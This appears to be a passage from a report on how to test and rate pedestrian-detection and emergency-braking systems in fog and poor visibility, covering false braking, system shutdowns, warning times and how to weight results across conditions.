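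Impact speed is a better guide to injury than the amount of speed lost in braking. A car that slows from 100 to 70 km/h and a car that stops from 30 km/h have both lost 30 km/h, but the first can still hit a pedestrian at 70 km/h. Gamerdinger and colleagues estimate severity with a statistical model of real pedestrian crashes. For a 40-year-old, the estimated chance of death is about 47% at 70 km/h, 5% at 50 km/h and less than 1% at 30 km/h. Braking from 70 to 50 km/h before impact would therefore prevent about nine in ten of these deaths, but a count of collisions would not show the improvement.

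Whole-product measures don't identify which part of the system is at fault, as AAA's runs with the Malibu showed. If two cars hit a dummy in fog at 30 km/h, the injury would be the same, but one manufacturer may need to improve its sensing and the other its braking software.

Perez and colleagues could read detections directly from their camera and radar. Independent testers of a finished car rarely can, so they must infer detection from warnings and braking. Euro NCAP defines the start of braking by finding the first moment when deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², then working back to when it passed 1 m/s². By that rule, the gentle slowing of the Tesla Model 3 in AAA's daytime runs doesn't count as emergency braking.

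A perception measure is more useful if it predicts collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a measure that its developers checked against the collision rate in simulations where the car responded to what the software detected. Field testers could similarly compare detection distances with impact speeds across several cars. If the two barely correlate, control software probably explains more of the difference between the cars than their sensors do.

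A rating should put the whole-product result first, because that is what a buyer gets. Perception measures are more useful for investigating a failure and for estimating performance at speeds too dangerous to test.

### Misses and false alarms

A more sensitive detector misses less but raises more false alarms, so a tester has to report both. Kaul and colleagues compared three detection systems on the nuScenes recordings, and the table gives their results for cars. The last column gives the total speed a car would have lost by braking for every false alarm.

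| System | Sensors | Real cars missed for some time | Phantom cars | Total speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | Lidar | 3,252 | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 3,554 | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 3,865 | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint produced more phantom objects than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms would have caused less braking because they didn't last as long. One AB3DMOT phantom stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It would never have required hard braking, but the car would have slowed by 26 km/h unnecessarily. Counting phantoms would give this one the same weight as one that lasted half a second.

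BEVFusion produced less than a tenth as many phantoms as AB3DMOT but missed 19% more cars. The comparison can't establish whether the added camera reduced the phantoms, because the researchers kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.1 and, as they acknowledge, that cut-off doesn't mean the same thing for all three systems. It may just have been stricter for BEVFusion. A fairer comparison would adjust all three systems to produce the same amount of false braking, then compare their misses.

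False alarms also need a unit that reflects how people drive, because a rate per image can make them seem rare. Suppose a system processes ten images a second and brakes when it has no reason to once in 100,000 images. An hour of driving produces 36,000 images, so this would happen about every 2.8 hours. Someone who drives for an hour a day would experience it two or three times a week. False braking per hour or per 1,000 km is much easier to judge, especially if the tester also reports how hard the car braked.

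Measuring a low rate of false braking takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes without cause less than once per 10,000 km of fog, a tester would need to drive about 30,000 km in fog with no false braking. Few independent trials could manage that. Testers can still drive through the same fog or spray with nothing in the road, which would reveal a system that brakes for the weather itself.

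NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off in a July 2026 letter. The agency requested details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, with counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for each. It also asked whether the changes led to more misses. That is a good question for any manufacturer, because drivers complain about needless braking but may not notice a missed detection until they crash.

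### Systems that switch themselves off

A system can improve its miss rate by shutting down whenever conditions are difficult. Suppose there are 1,000 encounters with pedestrians in fog. System A stays on throughout and misses 50 pedestrians, or 5%. System B switches off for the 600 encounters in the thickest fog, leaving them to the driver, and misses eight pedestrians in the other 400, or 2%.

Which system is safer depends on what the driver does. If B gives a clear warning and drivers overlook 3% of the 600 pedestrians, the car and driver together miss 26. If drivers don't realise that B is off and overlook 10%, they miss 68, which is more than the 50 A misses, even if A's drivers catch none of those. A tester therefore has to count what happens after a system switches off, even though switching off can be the right response to fog.

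Trials should therefore report availability, the share of time the system was working, separately for each condition. As with Tesla's crash rate, readers can learn little about fog from an overall figure. If 0.5% of driving is in fog, a system that always shuts down in fog can still be available 99.5% of the time. Euro NCAP's field data form instructs manufacturers to claim a condition only if the system works in it with "high availability", but gives no figure for "high".

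The way a detection rate is calculated can also hide a shutdown. Perez and colleagues divided the number of instants when a sensor detected the target by the number when it produced an output. That suited their experiment, but in a test of a finished car this formula would leave out any period when the camera had stopped reporting. It is safer to divide by the number of instants when the target was present.

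NHTSA guards against a similar loophole by counting any crash in which FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began. A crash therefore still counts if the system hands control back to the driver just before impact. Any trial of driver assistance should have a rule like this. Fifteen seconds is long enough that some of the counted crashes will be the driver's fault, but it's better to include those and sort them out later than to exclude crashes that investigators would then be unable to examine.

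### Warning time

In the crashes under investigation, drivers received a late warning or none. The July letter divides that failure into intervals that Tesla can measure. These intervals and the performance figures requested in the letter are a useful list of measurements for anyone designing a trial.

| Measure | Conditions or starting point |
|---|---|
| Maximum detection distance | Clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
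| Maximum classification distance | Clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| Accuracy of relative speed | Clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| Time to recognise an obscurity, such as a fog bank | From when it first comes into view |
| Time to decide whether to stay engaged | From recognition |
| Time to alert the driver | From first detecting the poor visibility |
| Time to disengage | From the alert |
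| Time to the crash, in each known case | From the last visibility alert |

Measuring recognition time and alert time separately would show whether the software was slow to recognise the fog or slow to alert the driver after recognising it. Those faults need different remedies. Asking for both detection and classification distances is useful for a similar reason, because a car may detect something ahead well before it identifies a person, and may not brake hard until then.

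Maximum detection distance is a weaker choice because a single detection at 120 m sets the maximum, even if the system usually detects the same object at 60 m. NHTSA's letter to Tesla asks for the visibility or fog density for each figure, but only where Tesla knows it. If Tesla has no measurements, it can explain how it expects performance to change. The letter sets no pass mark, and Tesla's answers don't appear to be public.

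How much warning a driver needs depends on what they have to do. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards fog that will cut its detection distance to 50 m needs to slow to 72 km/h before reaching it. If the driver takes 1.2 s to react, the delay Euro NCAP uses when a robot brakes in response to a collision warning, and then slows gently at 2 m/s², the manoeuvre takes about 5 s and 126 m. An alert that comes when the camera is already blind is too late, and a driver who is looking at a phone will need more time.

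Warnings of an imminent collision work on a shorter timescale. In one Euro NCAP test, the car approaches a pedestrian walking along the road in the same direction, and earns credit if it warns the driver at least 1.7 s before impact. A driver who takes 1.2 s to react to a warning at that threshold then has 0.5 s left. A car at 60 km/h that then braked at 4 m/s² would still hit the pedestrian at a relative speed of about 47 km/h. The threshold seems to be set for a driver who swerves, which is harder to do safely in fog or on a wet road. A warning before impact is not necessarily useful, so testers should compare the warning time with the time a particular manoeuvre takes.

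### The worst condition or the average

Once there are results for several conditions, someone will want a single number. An average weighted by exposure is the natural choice for estimating total harm. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, and two cars avoid a collision at these rates:

| | Clear air | Fog | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 99% | 50% | 98.5% |
| Car B | 97% | 90% | 96.9% |

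In 100,000 encounters, Car A would have 1,490 collisions and Car B 3,070. A rating based on the worst condition would favour Car B, even though Car B would have about twice as many collisions. A country that had to use one of these systems in all its cars should choose Car A's, unless the collisions in fog were much more severe.

Chance can also distort scores for the worst condition. If a car's true success rate is 90% in each of nine conditions, and a tester makes 20 runs in each, the lowest of the nine results will typically be about 80%. Adding more conditions tends to lower the minimum even if the car is no worse. The choice of conditions can also be unfair, since any camera will fail in thick enough fog.

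The worst single event is an even poorer measure. Kaul and colleagues found that every system they tested had at least one miss that reached their limit of 10 m/s² for required braking, so the worst event couldn't distinguish the systems. About 90% of the severe misses of cars in nuScenes were outside the test car's path, because the filter ignored lanes and included traffic on the other side of the road. Adding up the braking demand over all misses did distinguish the systems, but it also counted irrelevant cars.

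The strongest objection to the average is that its weights suit only some drivers. In the example above, Car B is better for anyone who has more than about 5% of their encounters in fog. Someone who commutes before dawn through a foggy valley could be well above that, but couldn't tell from the two averages that Car B is better for them. The weights may also be wrong. Nobody has good figures for how often cars encounter pedestrians in low sun, and a small error in the weight of a rare condition can change the ranking if performance in that condition is very poor.

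Some researchers compromise by giving the worst result extra weight. Gamerdinger and colleagues count the worst result in a scene 16 times and the next worst four times. With ten equally critical objects, the worst result accounts for 57% of the score. That would prevent nine easy detections from hiding one dangerous miss, but they don't derive the 16 from crash data, and a different weight could change how the systems rank.

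It's better to publish the average result and the result for the worst condition side by side, along with the result and number of runs for every condition and the weights used in the average. Readers can then apply their own weights and see whether the worst result comes from five runs or 500. A long table will confuse some buyers, but they can read the two headline figures and ignore the rest.

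A rating scheme can also set a minimum standard for each condition. Euro NCAP already does this in a small way, by awarding points for frontal collisions only if a car's pedestrian system operates from 10 km/h by day and at night. Similar minimum standards for impact speed in measured fog or on an unlit road would prevent good performance on clear days from making up for a serious failure in those conditions. Laboratories would have to be able to reproduce the required result, so darkness would be easier to start with than fog.
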